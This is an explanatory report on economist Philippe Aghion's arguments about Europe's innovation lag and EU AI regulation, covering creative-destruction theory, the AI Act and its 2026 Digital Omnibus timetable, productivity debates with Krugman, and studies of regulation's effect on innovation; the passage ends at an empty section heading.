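# Philippe Aghion on European AI regulation and Europe's innovation lag

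## Who Philippe Aghion is and what the EU AI Act does

Philippe Aghion is a French economist who argues that Europe missed the information technology revolution and may now miss the one in artificial intelligence (AI). He blames a shortage of risk capital, long-term research money and competition, as well as too many rules. He wants the European Union (EU) to regulate AI lightly and spend more on research, new firms and compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems.

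Philippe Aghion is a professor at the business school INSEAD and at the Collège de France in Paris, and a visiting professor at the London School of Economics (INSEAD, *About Philippe Aghion*). He previously taught at Harvard and University College London (Le Cercle des économistes, *Philippe Aghion*). He and Peter Howitt of Brown University shared half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for their theory of growth through creative destruction, and the other half went to Joel Mokyr for work on the preconditions of lasting growth (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

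Aghion speaks about AI policy in several roles. As a researcher, he estimates AI's effects on growth and jobs. In articles and interviews he gives his own opinions, often bluntly. In *Why Is Europe's Economy Falling Short?* (2026), a conversation with the MIT economist Simon Johnson, he called the EU institutions in Brussels "often a pain in the neck". He also co-chaired the AI Commission, the French expert group that reported to President Macron in 2024, and sat on the Senior Expert Council of the Transformative AI Strategy, an expert plan for Europe published in September 2026. Such reports are group work and may include statements Aghion would not have made on his own. He mentions that a European Research Council grant paid for his innovation lab at the Collège de France, which gives him a stake in one of the causes he supports.

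### Creative destruction

The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the term "creative destruction" for growth through new technologies and firms that displace old ones. When Aghion was a student, no mathematical model of growth included the idea. Aghion met Howitt at MIT in the autumn of 1987, when he was a first-year assistant professor and Howitt was visiting from Western Ontario, and they built their model that academic year, as Aghion recalled in the Nobel Prize's *Philippe Aghion* (2025).

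In the model, a firm pays for research because it expects that success will make it, for a while, the only seller of a better product. The extra profit from that position, which economists call a rent, repays the research. But the next innovator learns from the first, improves on the product and takes the market. So each innovation destroys the profits of the one before, and everyone who invests in research knows that the same will happen to them.

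A formula at the core of the model, which Aghion and Howitt published in 1992, makes the tension easier to see. In simplified form, the value of an innovation is

V = π / (r + p)

where π is the yearly profit while the firm leads, r is the interest rate, and p is the yearly rate at which a better innovation arrives and wipes the profit out. Take a firm that earns €10 million a year when the interest rate is 5%. If p is also 5%, its innovation is worth €100 million. If p is 15%, it is worth only €50 million.

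Faster progress tomorrow therefore makes research less rewarding today, which is the case for giving innovators some protection, such as patents. But a firm that faces a replacement rate of 15% could also gain €50 million by pushing the rate back down to 5% without inventing anything. It can buy up rivals, withhold data they need, or lobby for rules they cannot meet. Aghion describes this as a central contradiction of growth, in which past innovators use their rents to block new ones, and says a market economy has to manage the conflict without removing the reward for innovation.

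His usual modern example is Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which grew fast during the IT revolution and then, he argues, discouraged new entrants. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* summarises his evidence: the rate at which Americans created new firms fell sharply after 2000, while the average mark-up of prices over costs rose. The theory would predict both trends, but they do not prove that the giants caused the drop in new firms.

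Aghion still sees a role for government. Under the theory, strong competition policy is needed because incumbents will not restrain themselves. Workers at displaced firms also lose out. In *Only creative destruction will boost European competitiveness* (Project Syndicate, 2025), he pairs his case for disruption with Danish-style "flexicurity", under which firms can dismiss workers fairly easily and the state supports their incomes while they retrain.

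### Imitation and the technological frontier

The technological frontier is the most advanced technology in use anywhere. A country well behind it can grow quickly by copying, because the machines already exist and work, and others have already made the expensive mistakes. Such a country needs savings, engineers and competent managers. Banks are well suited to financing this growth, because a lender can judge a proposed steel mill or car plant by looking at one abroad. Large, established firms also suit this kind of growth. Shielding them from rivals does limited harm, because their profits pay for the next factory and it is already clear what that factory should make.

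A country at the technological frontier has nobody to copy. Most new projects fail, and no ministry or bank can tell beforehand which will succeed, so the country has to let many people try and let most of them give up. That requires basic research, easy entry and exit of firms, and a different kind of finance. A bank that lends to a start-up gets back its loan plus interest at best, and nothing if the firm folds. A venture capital fund buys shares, so one great success can cover the losses from many failures. Bank lending and protected national champions, which served the country well while it was catching up, can now hinder it.

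Aghion uses this distinction to explain Europe's postwar growth. He told Johnson that between 1945 and the late 1980s, income per person in today's eurozone was catching up with the American level, largely because Europeans rebuilt their destroyed capital and adopted technology the United States already had. They then failed to switch to innovation at the frontier.

Aghion admits that China is an awkward case for him. He had expected it to fall into the "middle-income trap", where growth from copying ends before growth from invention begins. Instead, Chinese governments combined state support with competition between regions and between firms. The distinction between imitation and invention may still be right, but it is a weaker guide to which institutions a country needs at the frontier, because more than one set seems to work.

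### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

In the theory, regulation can be a barrier to entry, a cost or rule that keeps new firms out of a market. Suppose, for example, that a law requires every seller of software that screens job applicants to test and document its product, and that the lawyers, testers and auditors cost each firm €300,000 a year regardless of its sales.

A start-up with sales of €1.5 million and a profit margin of 10% earns €150,000 before this €300,000 cost and loses €150,000 after it. An incumbent with sales of €3 billion and the same margin earns €300 million before the cost and €299.7 million after it. The rule costs the start-up 20% of its sales and the incumbent 0.01%. If investors expect the start-up to lose money because of the rule, they won't fund it, and the incumbent will avoid a rival at little cost. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary, the AI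 Commission's advice rests on the same point, that overregulation hinders start-ups more than it restrains large firms.

This argument depends on the cost being fixed. If the cost grows with sales, or if the law spares small firms, their disadvantage shrinks and may even become an advantage. A rule can also help an unknown firm, since a hospital may be more willing to buy from a three-year-old company whose product has passed an official check. Whether the EU's AI law is a barrier to entry therefore depends on which duties it imposes on whom.

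### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets duties according to the risk a system poses. It binds "providers", who develop AI and put it on the market, and "deployers", the organisations that use it in their work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that a provider outside the EU must comply if it sells in the EU or if customers in the EU use its system's output. An American company therefore has the same duties in France as a French one, but a French start-up usually begins at home and so faces them earlier. The Act exempts systems for purely military or national security purposes. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

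A short list of uses is banned outright. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The Act also forbids:

- "social scoring" that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting from a person's profile alone whether that person will commit a crime;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV;
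- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to deduce someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation.

Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or stopping an imminent terrorist attack, and they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

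The heaviest duties on ordinary companies concern "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check before sale. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* gives medical devices and vehicles as examples. A system is also high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, education or employment. A provider can avoid this second classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

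The job-screening software in the example above would normally be high-risk. Its provider must run a risk management process for as long as the software is in use, test the software against measures chosen in advance, check the training data for bias and gaps, and keep technical documentation. Most of that work costs about the same for ten customers as for ten thousand, so Aghion's worry has a real basis here.

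Zach Meyers (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, expects in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that high-risk uses will be a small minority of all AI applications. He thinks the light duties on the rest are not a serious barrier to entry. He also points out that providers only have to deal with risks they can reasonably reduce, down to a level "judged to be acceptable". But he finds the categories crude, because all AI that evaluates what students have learned counts as high-risk, however useful or harmless it is. He also warns that member states are giving enforcement to different kinds of authority, which may interpret the same words differently.

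Transparency duties apply much more widely but are much less demanding. The main ones, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* (2026), are that chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and that deepfakes and other AI-generated content must carry labels and machine-readable marks.

The last group of duties concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Providers must document these models, inform the companies that build on them, and meet rules on copyright and training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the dangers. This category covers models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available, which in practice means frontier AI. The burden rises with capability, which is the reverse of the job-screening example. Most of the companies that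 have these extra duties are not European, but a European newcomer that tried to build a frontier model would have them too.

The maximum fines can be proportionally larger for small firms. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives a ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, that ceiling is 30% of a year's sales, though regulators can fine far less.

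### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act takes effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the dates of several stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the text of the amendment.

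| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Date before the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Same |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; EU enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Machine-readable marking, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New rule |
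| High-risk systems: listed purposes | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems: regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The part of the Act most likely to be a barrier to entry has therefore not yet begun to apply. Aghion told Johnson in June 2026 that parts of the law may need revision to keep it from becoming such a barrier. That is a forecast, and nobody can yet check it against what high-risk providers do. Firms may react before the rules apply, however. Meyers writes that technology companies appear to have slowed or paused some AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act.

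In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council give three reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. The standards matter a good deal to small firms. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it must work out for itself what "appropriate" testing means, and start-ups have fewer lawyers to help with this.

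The amendment also lightens some duties directly. All small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems may now use a simplified form of quality management previously reserved for the very smallest. Companies that have just outgrown that size get lower ceilings on many fines. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

One transitional rule, however, favors incumbents. If a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before its deadline, its provider can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. An incumbent that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged, while a start-up that launches a near-identical tool in January 2028 would have to comply in full. Software rarely stays the same for long, so the advantage will probably wear off after a few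 major updates, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

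## Why Aghion says Europe fell behind

### From catching up to mid-tech

After the war, Europeans copied American technologies of the Second Industrial Revolution, such as electric power and the internal combustion engine. Aghion notes in *Europe is falling behind, can it pick up the pace* that American companies had rolled these out in the 1920s and 1930s. He argues that once the catch-up ended in the late 1980s, Europe missed information technology and then biotechnology.

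Aghion told reporters on the day he won the Nobel Prize that Europe had stayed "mid-tech incremental", according to AFP's *Europe cannot let US, China be 'technological leaders'* (2025). Mid-tech incremental innovation steadily improves established products, such as car engines. He makes exceptions for aerospace, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from a 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In the foreword, also published separately as *Draghi's Report* (2024), he writes that car companies have dominated Europe's top three corporate investors in research for twenty years. The American top three were car and drug companies in the early 2000s but are now all technology companies. Nobody has built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in the past fifty years, while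 all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were founded in that period.

The dates roughly fit too. According to Draghi's full report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), EU labour productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, and has since fallen below 80%. Aghion puts the end of the catch-up in the 1980s because he looks at income per person, which also depends on how much people work. Productivity kept catching up until the mid-1990s, when the internet began to spread. The two accounts are not independent, however, because the report's figures come from research by Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues, and Aghion (2024) used Bergeaud's work to teach the same history at the Collège de France.

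### The causes he names

Aghion ranks the lack of a real single market first among the reasons Europe fell behind. The EU has about 440 million consumers, but member states add their own rules on top of EU ones, a practice known as gold-plating. A start-up therefore has to expand one country at a time and faces a new fixed cost in each.

He also points to a lack of capital, since European venture funds, pension funds and insurers put far less money into young companies than their American counterparts do. Europeans therefore start companies but struggle to expand them, and many sell to a larger company or leave. Draghi reports that close to 30% of the "unicorns" founded in Europe, start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021.

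Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said in a speech quoted in DW's *AI* (2026) that European households have about €12 trillion in savings but put most of it into property and government bonds. The shortage of risk capital may also result partly from the fragmented market. If the most promising companies leave because they cannot grow at home, European investors have less to invest in.

Aghion complains that research grants are too short, as well as that research budgets are too small. France's National Research Agency funds projects for three to five years, and the European Research Council usually for five. Scientists who must show results that soon and then reapply have good reason to choose safe projects. Aghion prefers France's LABEX programme, which funded laboratories for nine or ten years.

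He also thinks Europeans are too afraid of failure. He told Johnson that in the France of his childhood, failure brought ridicule and a dunce cap, while Americans encourage people to try again. This is the weakest item on his list because it rests on anecdote, and founders may be cautious simply because they know nobody will finance a second attempt.

Aghion also blames the EU's own rules. Its budget rules cap deficits at 3% of GDP whether a government borrows for laboratories or for pensions. Its competition rules held back industrial policy, meaning state support for chosen sectors, while the US defence research agency DARPA paid rival teams to work on the same problem. He thinks the EU was also wrong to block a merger between the train makers Alstom and Siemens, because it overlooked competition from Chinese high-speed trains. This seems to conflict with his warnings about incumbents,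 but he answers that a dominant firm is not necessarily a problem if others can still enter its market.

The deficit rule probably explains less than he suggests, at least for research. The EU's public sector spends about as much on research and innovation as the American one as a share of GDP, but only a tenth of that money is spent at the EU level. EU innovation programmes rarely finance disruptive work and mostly support fairly mature organisations, according to IEP Bocconi's *EU Innovation Policy* (2024). The way Europe spends its public research money may be a bigger problem than the amount.

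Aghion adds too much regulation to the list, though most of these causes are much older than any law on AI.

All of them are meant to explain one puzzle. Aghion told Johnson that Europe accounts for 25% of the scientific citations behind the world's breakthrough patents, yet produces few of the breakthroughs. That is a good share, since the EU produces about 17% of world GDP, but it does not support his stronger statement, in his own article, that the underlying research comes "largely" from Europe. La Fabrique's *How do disruptive innovations start* (2025) rejects the puzzle itself. It finds a weak research system and an industry that does too little innovation, rather than a poor connection between the two. If that is right, better finance for start-ups would fix only part of the problem.

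### How large the gap is

DW's report on Aghion's views put American GDP per head at nearly twice the EU's. That is about right at market exchange rates, and Jacobin's *Make Europe Productive Again* (2025) gives a similar ratio. But many things cost less in Europe, and a rise in the dollar makes Europeans look poorer even if their output hasn't changed. Economists often use purchasing power parity (PPP) instead, which adjusts for differences in price levels. On that basis, according to the Draghi report, EU GDP per head was 34% below the American level in 2023, so the American figure was about 1.5 times the EU's. The gap had been 31% in 2002, so it widened by three percentage points in two decades, a much milder decline than "nearly twice" suggests.

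The report estimates that lower productivity accounts for about 70% of the PPP gap, and differences in how much people work for the rest, about 10 of the 34 points. But for Germany and France, Banque de France's *Revisiting the European performance gap vis-à-vis the United States* (2025) finds that shorter working hours explain the largest part of the gap, and lower output per hour somewhat more than a third. In 2000, output per hour in the two countries was, if anything, slightly higher than in the US. Their productivity gap has opened since then, as Aghion's explanation requires, but it is not the main reason Germans and French people have lower incomes than Americans.

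Employees work an average of about 1,350 hours a year in Germany, 1,500 in France and 1,800 in the US, according to *Why Isn't Europe Poorer Than the US?* (Marin, 2026). At the same output per hour, an American would produce a third more in a year than a German. Long holidays are partly a choice, and a shortage of venture capital does not explain them.

Excluding the technology sector, EU productivity growth over the past twenty years would have been about equal to American growth, according to the Draghi report. Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy*, an October 2026 article by Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce, attributes only about a fifth of the productivity gap to 13 American technology giants. Both estimates can be true, because the Draghi figure concerns growth in a whole sector, while the newer one concerns the present gap and 13 companies. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce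 conclude that how widely an economy uses a technology matters much more than who makes it.

### The case that Europe is not falling behind

Paul Krugman, another Nobel laureate, accepts that European productivity has grown more slowly but denies that Europeans have lost ground. Measured at each year's prices and adjusted for PPP, output per hour worked in the euro area was 86% of the American level in 2000 and 87% in 2024, according to Krugman in *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*.

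His explanation is that the US specialises in goods that keep getting cheaper. Suppose IT makes up 10% of the American economy and none of Europe's, and that productivity rises by 10% a year in IT and not at all elsewhere. Statisticians will record growth of 1% a year in the US and zero in Europe. But if competition makes computers cheaper as fast as productivity rises, Europeans benefit when they buy them, and an hour of European work keeps its relative value.

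In *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano reply that Krugman's method cannot measure growth because it changes the yardstick every year. If a country doubles its output of computers while their price halves, the method records no gain. Adjusted for each country's own inflation, output per hour grew by 0.85% a year in France and 1.93% in the US. Krugman answers in *Europe Versus America* that their method oddly implies Dutch workers were 25% more productive than Americans in 2000, which few people believed at the time. Aghion and his co-authors say they are comfortable with the idea that the Dutch were ahead.

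Krugman makes the stronger case on living standards. Aghion and his co-authors assert that the American lead in technology has created a growing gap in wages and profits, but they give no data. The two sides hardly disagree on innovation, though, since Krugman's explanation assumes that the US makes the technology and Europe buys it.

Krugman's rival explanation is a bigger problem for Aghion. Krugman argues that IT companies settle in Silicon Valley because other IT companies are already there, so an early lead sustains itself. He points out that measured productivity growth differs more between California and the rest of the US than between the US and Europe. Texas has the American single market, American venture capital and DARPA, but it has not matched California either. Aghion could answer that good institutions decide whether a continent gets any such cluster at all. But that would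 make them only a necessary condition, and adopting them now might not be enough.

Britain also fits his explanation poorly. He praises its powerful institutional investors, but over twenty years output per hour grew more in the EU than in Britain or Japan, according to BNP Paribas' *European productivity*.

Other critics doubt the growth figures. In *The Grand Illusion*, Baker takes up Seth Ackerman's argument that American statisticians adjust for quality improvements differently from European ones. For example, the official US price index for televisions fell by almost 70% in ten years, mostly because the sets improved. If European agencies adjust less for quality, the same televisions will add less to Europe's measured growth. Aghion and his co-authors concede that the size of the gap is uncertain, but say that no proposed correction comes close to removing it.

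Marin agrees with Krugman that cheap imported technology has protected European living standards so far, but is more worried about the future. China now competes with Germany in cars, machine tools and chemicals, the mid-tech industries that Europe kept when it fell behind in IT, and the German economy has stagnated since 2019.

### What missing AI would cost

Aghion thinks AI could raise growth a good deal, so a Europe that missed it would fall further behind. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimate that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu arrives at about 0.07. Both multiply the same four numbers:

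| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI will pay for itself | 23% | 50% |
| Labour costs saved on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of income, adjusted for exposure | 57% | 57% |
| **Gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** |

In a country that produces €40,000 per person a year, AI would raise annual output per person after a decade by about €280 on Acemoglu's estimate and about €2,700 on Aghion's.

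Exposure makes the biggest difference, a factor of three. The 19.9% comes from a study of which tasks language models could greatly speed up. Aghion and Bunel chose a study of the abilities that jobs require, which gives about 60%. That study counts tasks rather than their share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. Using 19.9% instead of 60% lowers their estimate to about 0.23 points a year.

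Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on the other two inputs. The 23% comes from research on computer vision at the prices of the time, and using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. They let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. For cost savings, they include an experiment in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with AI. Acemoglu left it out because the task was too narrow. All these studies tested AI from 2023 or earlier, which was far weaker than today's, so Acemoglu's figure now looks much too low.

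Their full range is 0.07 to 1.24 points, which includes Acemoglu's result. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* falls in between, at 0.25 to 0.6. As a cross-check, Aghion and Bunel compare AI with earlier technologies. A boost like the one from electricity in 1920s Europe would add 1.3 points a year, and one like the American IT boom would add 0.8. They expect such a boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. But AI may also help people find new ideas, and that effect could last. Aghion told Johnson that it could add at least another 0.2 points a year. Too little competition in AI would reduce the gains.

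These are estimates of what a country gains when its companies use AI, whoever built it. Europe could still get most of the 0.68 points without building a single frontier model if its companies adopted American ones quickly and well. The economist Jonathan Haskel doubts that they will. His central estimate, in MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, is that AI will add up to 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and only about 0.3 in Europe. He bases this on past investment in software, research and other intangible assets. The difference in growth would put Europe about another 7% behind over ten years.

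### Europe's position in 2026

Europe is far behind in frontier AI. The Draghi report found that roughly 70% of the foundation models developed between 2017 and 2024 were American. In July 2026, DW described the French company Mistral as an exception in a field led by American firms and, to a lesser degree, Chinese ones. The same month, Krugman (2026) called Europe "almost completely shut out of the AI boom" in *European vs. U.S. Economic Performance*. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce think it unlikely that a frontier lab outside the US and China will win a significant share of the market in the foreseeable future.

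The gap in investment is just as large. DW reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $650 billion (about €570 billion) in data centres in 2026. That is roughly three quarters of the €750–800 billion a year that Draghi wanted for the whole EU economy.

Europe's adoption of AI looks much better. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce report that a larger share of working-age adults uses generative AI in the EU than in the US, and that the median member state ranks 27th in the world for ChatGPT messages per person, while the US ranks 51st. Europe was slower than the US to take up cloud computing and e-commerce, so this may be a real change. But messages per person are a poor measure of how companies use AI, and most of the gains that Aghion and Bunel estimate depend on companies using it.

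Dependence on foreign models also carries a risk that growth estimates don't include. Krugman is relaxed about Europe's GDP, but he worries that the US or China could one day cut Europe off from technology it needs.

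## How much regulation of AI Aghion wants

Aghion blames excessive rules for part of Europe's lag, but he does not want AI left unregulated. His tone varies a good deal. Within one week in June 2026, he said both that parts of the AI Act might need revision and that the Act "goes too far".

### His statements from 2024 to late 2026

The first rules Aghion wanted to change concerned data. In its 2024 report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which he co-chaired, proposed modernising the mandate and board of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, abolishing some prior authorisations for access to health data, and shortening response times. These were group recommendations, but Aghion went further himself in June 2026, when he told Johnson that the CNIL had created excessive barriers for start-ups and venture capital firms. His evidence was that several Silicon Valley investors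 had told him they would happily invest in France if it had less red tape. Investors have an interest in saying so, and their complaint may have been about labour law or taxes as much as privacy.

By December 2025 he was complaining about regulation in general. "We regulate too much, but we don't invest enough," he told Euronews (2025), and he asked for simpler rules where existing ones discourage new firms.

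Aghion explained his reasoning most fully in *Comment éviter le pire avec l'IA?*, an April 2026 debate in Le Monde with Charles Ferguson, a documentary maker and investor in AI start-ups. Aghion said that the law always lags behind technology, so rules tend to pile up in layers. He said large companies have the lawyers to cope with this, but it discourages newcomers. He still called regulation indispensable. He said it should adapt without creating obstacles for new firms, which he called "pas simple" (not simple).

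In May, Aghion told DW at the Brussels Economic Forum that people want protection and that "some regulations will make us even more attractive".

In June Aghion told Johnson that Europe should regulate AI, "but not too much". Two days later he called for a "minimal amount of smart regulations" at an investment forum, according to Lin's *Nobel Laureate Aghion steps into the ring, fighting for European innovation* (2026). He was harshest in Barcelona on 16 June. He said that Europe had a "regulatory millefeuille", a reference to the many-layered pastry, and that the AI Act went too far, although he favoured some limits on the technology, according to Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026).

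In November Aghion urged the EU to encourage new AI companies, relax its limits on state aid and protect workers better, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026).

In the spring and summer interviews, Aghion never named a duty in the AI Act that he would remove. His phrase "goes too far" could mean that he wants a shorter list of high-risk uses, less paperwork for the same list, or only better coordination with other laws.

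He also told both June audiences that too many rules would drive AI to countries with fewer. This can be true even if rules could also attract business, because customers get the protection while developers pay to comply. The net effect depends on whether the extra amount buyers will pay for a compliant product exceeds the cost of compliance, and Aghion offers no estimate. The AI Act also gives developers less reason to leave than most laws do, because it applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU too.

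### Light rules for entrants, strict ones for incumbents

His statements are more consistent when read as a view about who the rules should apply to. The Digital Markets Act imposes competition duties only on the largest online platforms. Aghion told Johnson that the EU should promote data sharing and extend that law's approach across the AI value chain, from chips and data centres to models and finished applications.

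He did not say what this would involve. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, rent out computing capacity and also build or finance AI models. A rule like those in the Digital Markets Act could require them to offer rival model developers the same terms as their own teams, or to let customers move to another cloud cheaply. Such a rule would not add to start-ups' costs.

In Aghion and Howitt's model, lighter duties on a new firm raise its expected profit, and competition rules stop the leader from delaying its own replacement. The two measures conflict a little, because every entrant hopes to become the leader, and competition rules would then make it easier to replace. Applying those rules only to giants keeps the conflict small. In the Le Monde debate, Aghion valued Mistral at about €12 billion, so the company would have to grow enormously before such rules affected it.

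Ferguson doubts that the competition half of this programme would work. He said that antitrust cases are slow and ineffective on both sides of the Atlantic, and that America's start-ups do more to prevent monopolies. Google, for instance, now has to compete with new AI models. Aghion agreed about the start-ups and turned to Europe's shortage of venture capital, without defending antitrust. In his 2025 article for Project Syndicate, he criticised European competition policy for concentrating on rivalry between established European companies and giving little attention to new ones.

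A harder problem is that a company's size is a poor guide to whether it can cause the harms the AI Act addresses. A company has to be large to shut rivals out of a market, but a firm with five employees can sell a hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of people. Lighter duties for small firms would help them enter the market partly by weakening safeguards for the people the law is meant to protect.

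### Precaution and catastrophic risk

Aghion says little about catastrophic risk in these interviews, but he rejects slowing AI down on the basis of the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it. He told Le Monde that he recognised the dangers, but that if Europe held AI back, the technology would advance in countries where the dangers are even greater. In 2023, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others supported a proposal to pause AI research for six months. Asked about the proposal, Ferguson called it ridiculous because China and Russia would carry on, and Aghion agreed that the idea was unsound.

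The dangers Aghion discusses at length are economic and political: lost jobs, inequality, monopolies, billionaires who capture governments, and voters who turn to populism. He also fears that children who use AI too early will never learn to think for themselves. He mainly points to others' work on the worst harms. He praised the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for looking for ways to reduce these harms, and compared their research to the development of antiviral drugs. He does not discuss the AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk, the part of the law most directly relevant to a catastrophe.

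His is a good argument against a pause in Europe alone but a much weaker one against safety requirements, because the EU can require tests of any model sold there, wherever the developer built it.

By October 2026, much of the European debate was about whether the rules were strong enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with AI agents had revived calls for a law on who pays when AI causes harm. The EU had earlier withdrawn a proposed AI liability directive. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the EU insisted the AI Act was powerful enough, since companies must assess and reduce risks or face huge fines and even bans.

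Liability might suit Aghion's theory better than documentation duties do, because a careful start-up would pay little in advance. But a start-up that causes great harm may be unable to pay the damages, which is one reason to check products beforehand.

### The study of French firms near 50 employees

Aghion's best evidence that regulation discourages innovation comes from French labour law. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) study firms close to 50 employees, the size at which many extra duties begin. At 50 employees, a firm must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A firm with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and so less reason to invent something that would make it grow.

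The three economists matched tax records with patents for 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007. All had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line as firms get larger, but drops sharply just below 50 employees. Above the threshold it rises again, but more slowly.

Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the second test measures how the same firms reacted when foreign demand for their products grew. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents on average. The increase was far smaller at firms with 45 to 49 employees.

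Using a model fitted to these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits, reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, and lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They measured only the costs, and add that the rules could still be worthwhile if society values job security very highly.

The study supports the general claim that regulation can reduce innovation, but it is weak support for what Aghion says about AI. Most of the loss comes from existing firms innovating less, and the sample leaves out the smallest firms, the size at which most start-ups begin. The study therefore provides little evidence about barriers to entry.

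The damage is also confined to incremental patents. A firm will bear the cost of passing 50 employees for an invention that takes it far beyond that size, but not for one that takes it to 52. Labour rules of this kind would therefore not explain Aghion's main complaint about Europe, which is that it produces incremental innovations and misses the breakthroughs. The three economists acknowledge that the wider research is divided. Griffith and Macartney compared the subsidiaries of multinationals across countries and found that job protection hurt radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

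The AI Act also works differently. Its duties depend mainly on what a product does, so a firm cannot avoid them by staying small. Another difference is that software companies often innovate without patenting anything. The closest parallel to the French threshold is the relief the Act gives small and medium-sized companies. A firm that will lose this relief when it grows has the same incentive to stay small as the French firm with 49 employees. Lighter rules for small entrants, which Aghion's argument seems to favour, could therefore create a new threshold of the kind he criticises. The Digital Omnibus reduces this risk by extending some of the relief to companies that have just outgrown the limit.

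### Measured effects of EU digital rules

Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, is more relevant to the question. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that investment in EU technology ventures fell relative to the US after the law took effect.

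These results support Aghion's claim about entry more directly than his own study does. But they don't measure what users gained in privacy, and the investment study covers a period when nobody knew how strictly authorities would enforce the law.

Some of the cost may also come from uneven enforcement. Meyers notes that authorities have interpreted the GDPR differently across member states and sometimes within them, so companies could not comply once and sell everywhere. If that is the main problem, better coordination would help more than weaker rules.

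The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can measure their effects in the same way yet. Meyers cites Eurostat's January 2025 finding that only 13.48% of European companies used AI, but those duties could have been at most a minor cause of such a low share.

### The case that regulation is not the main problem

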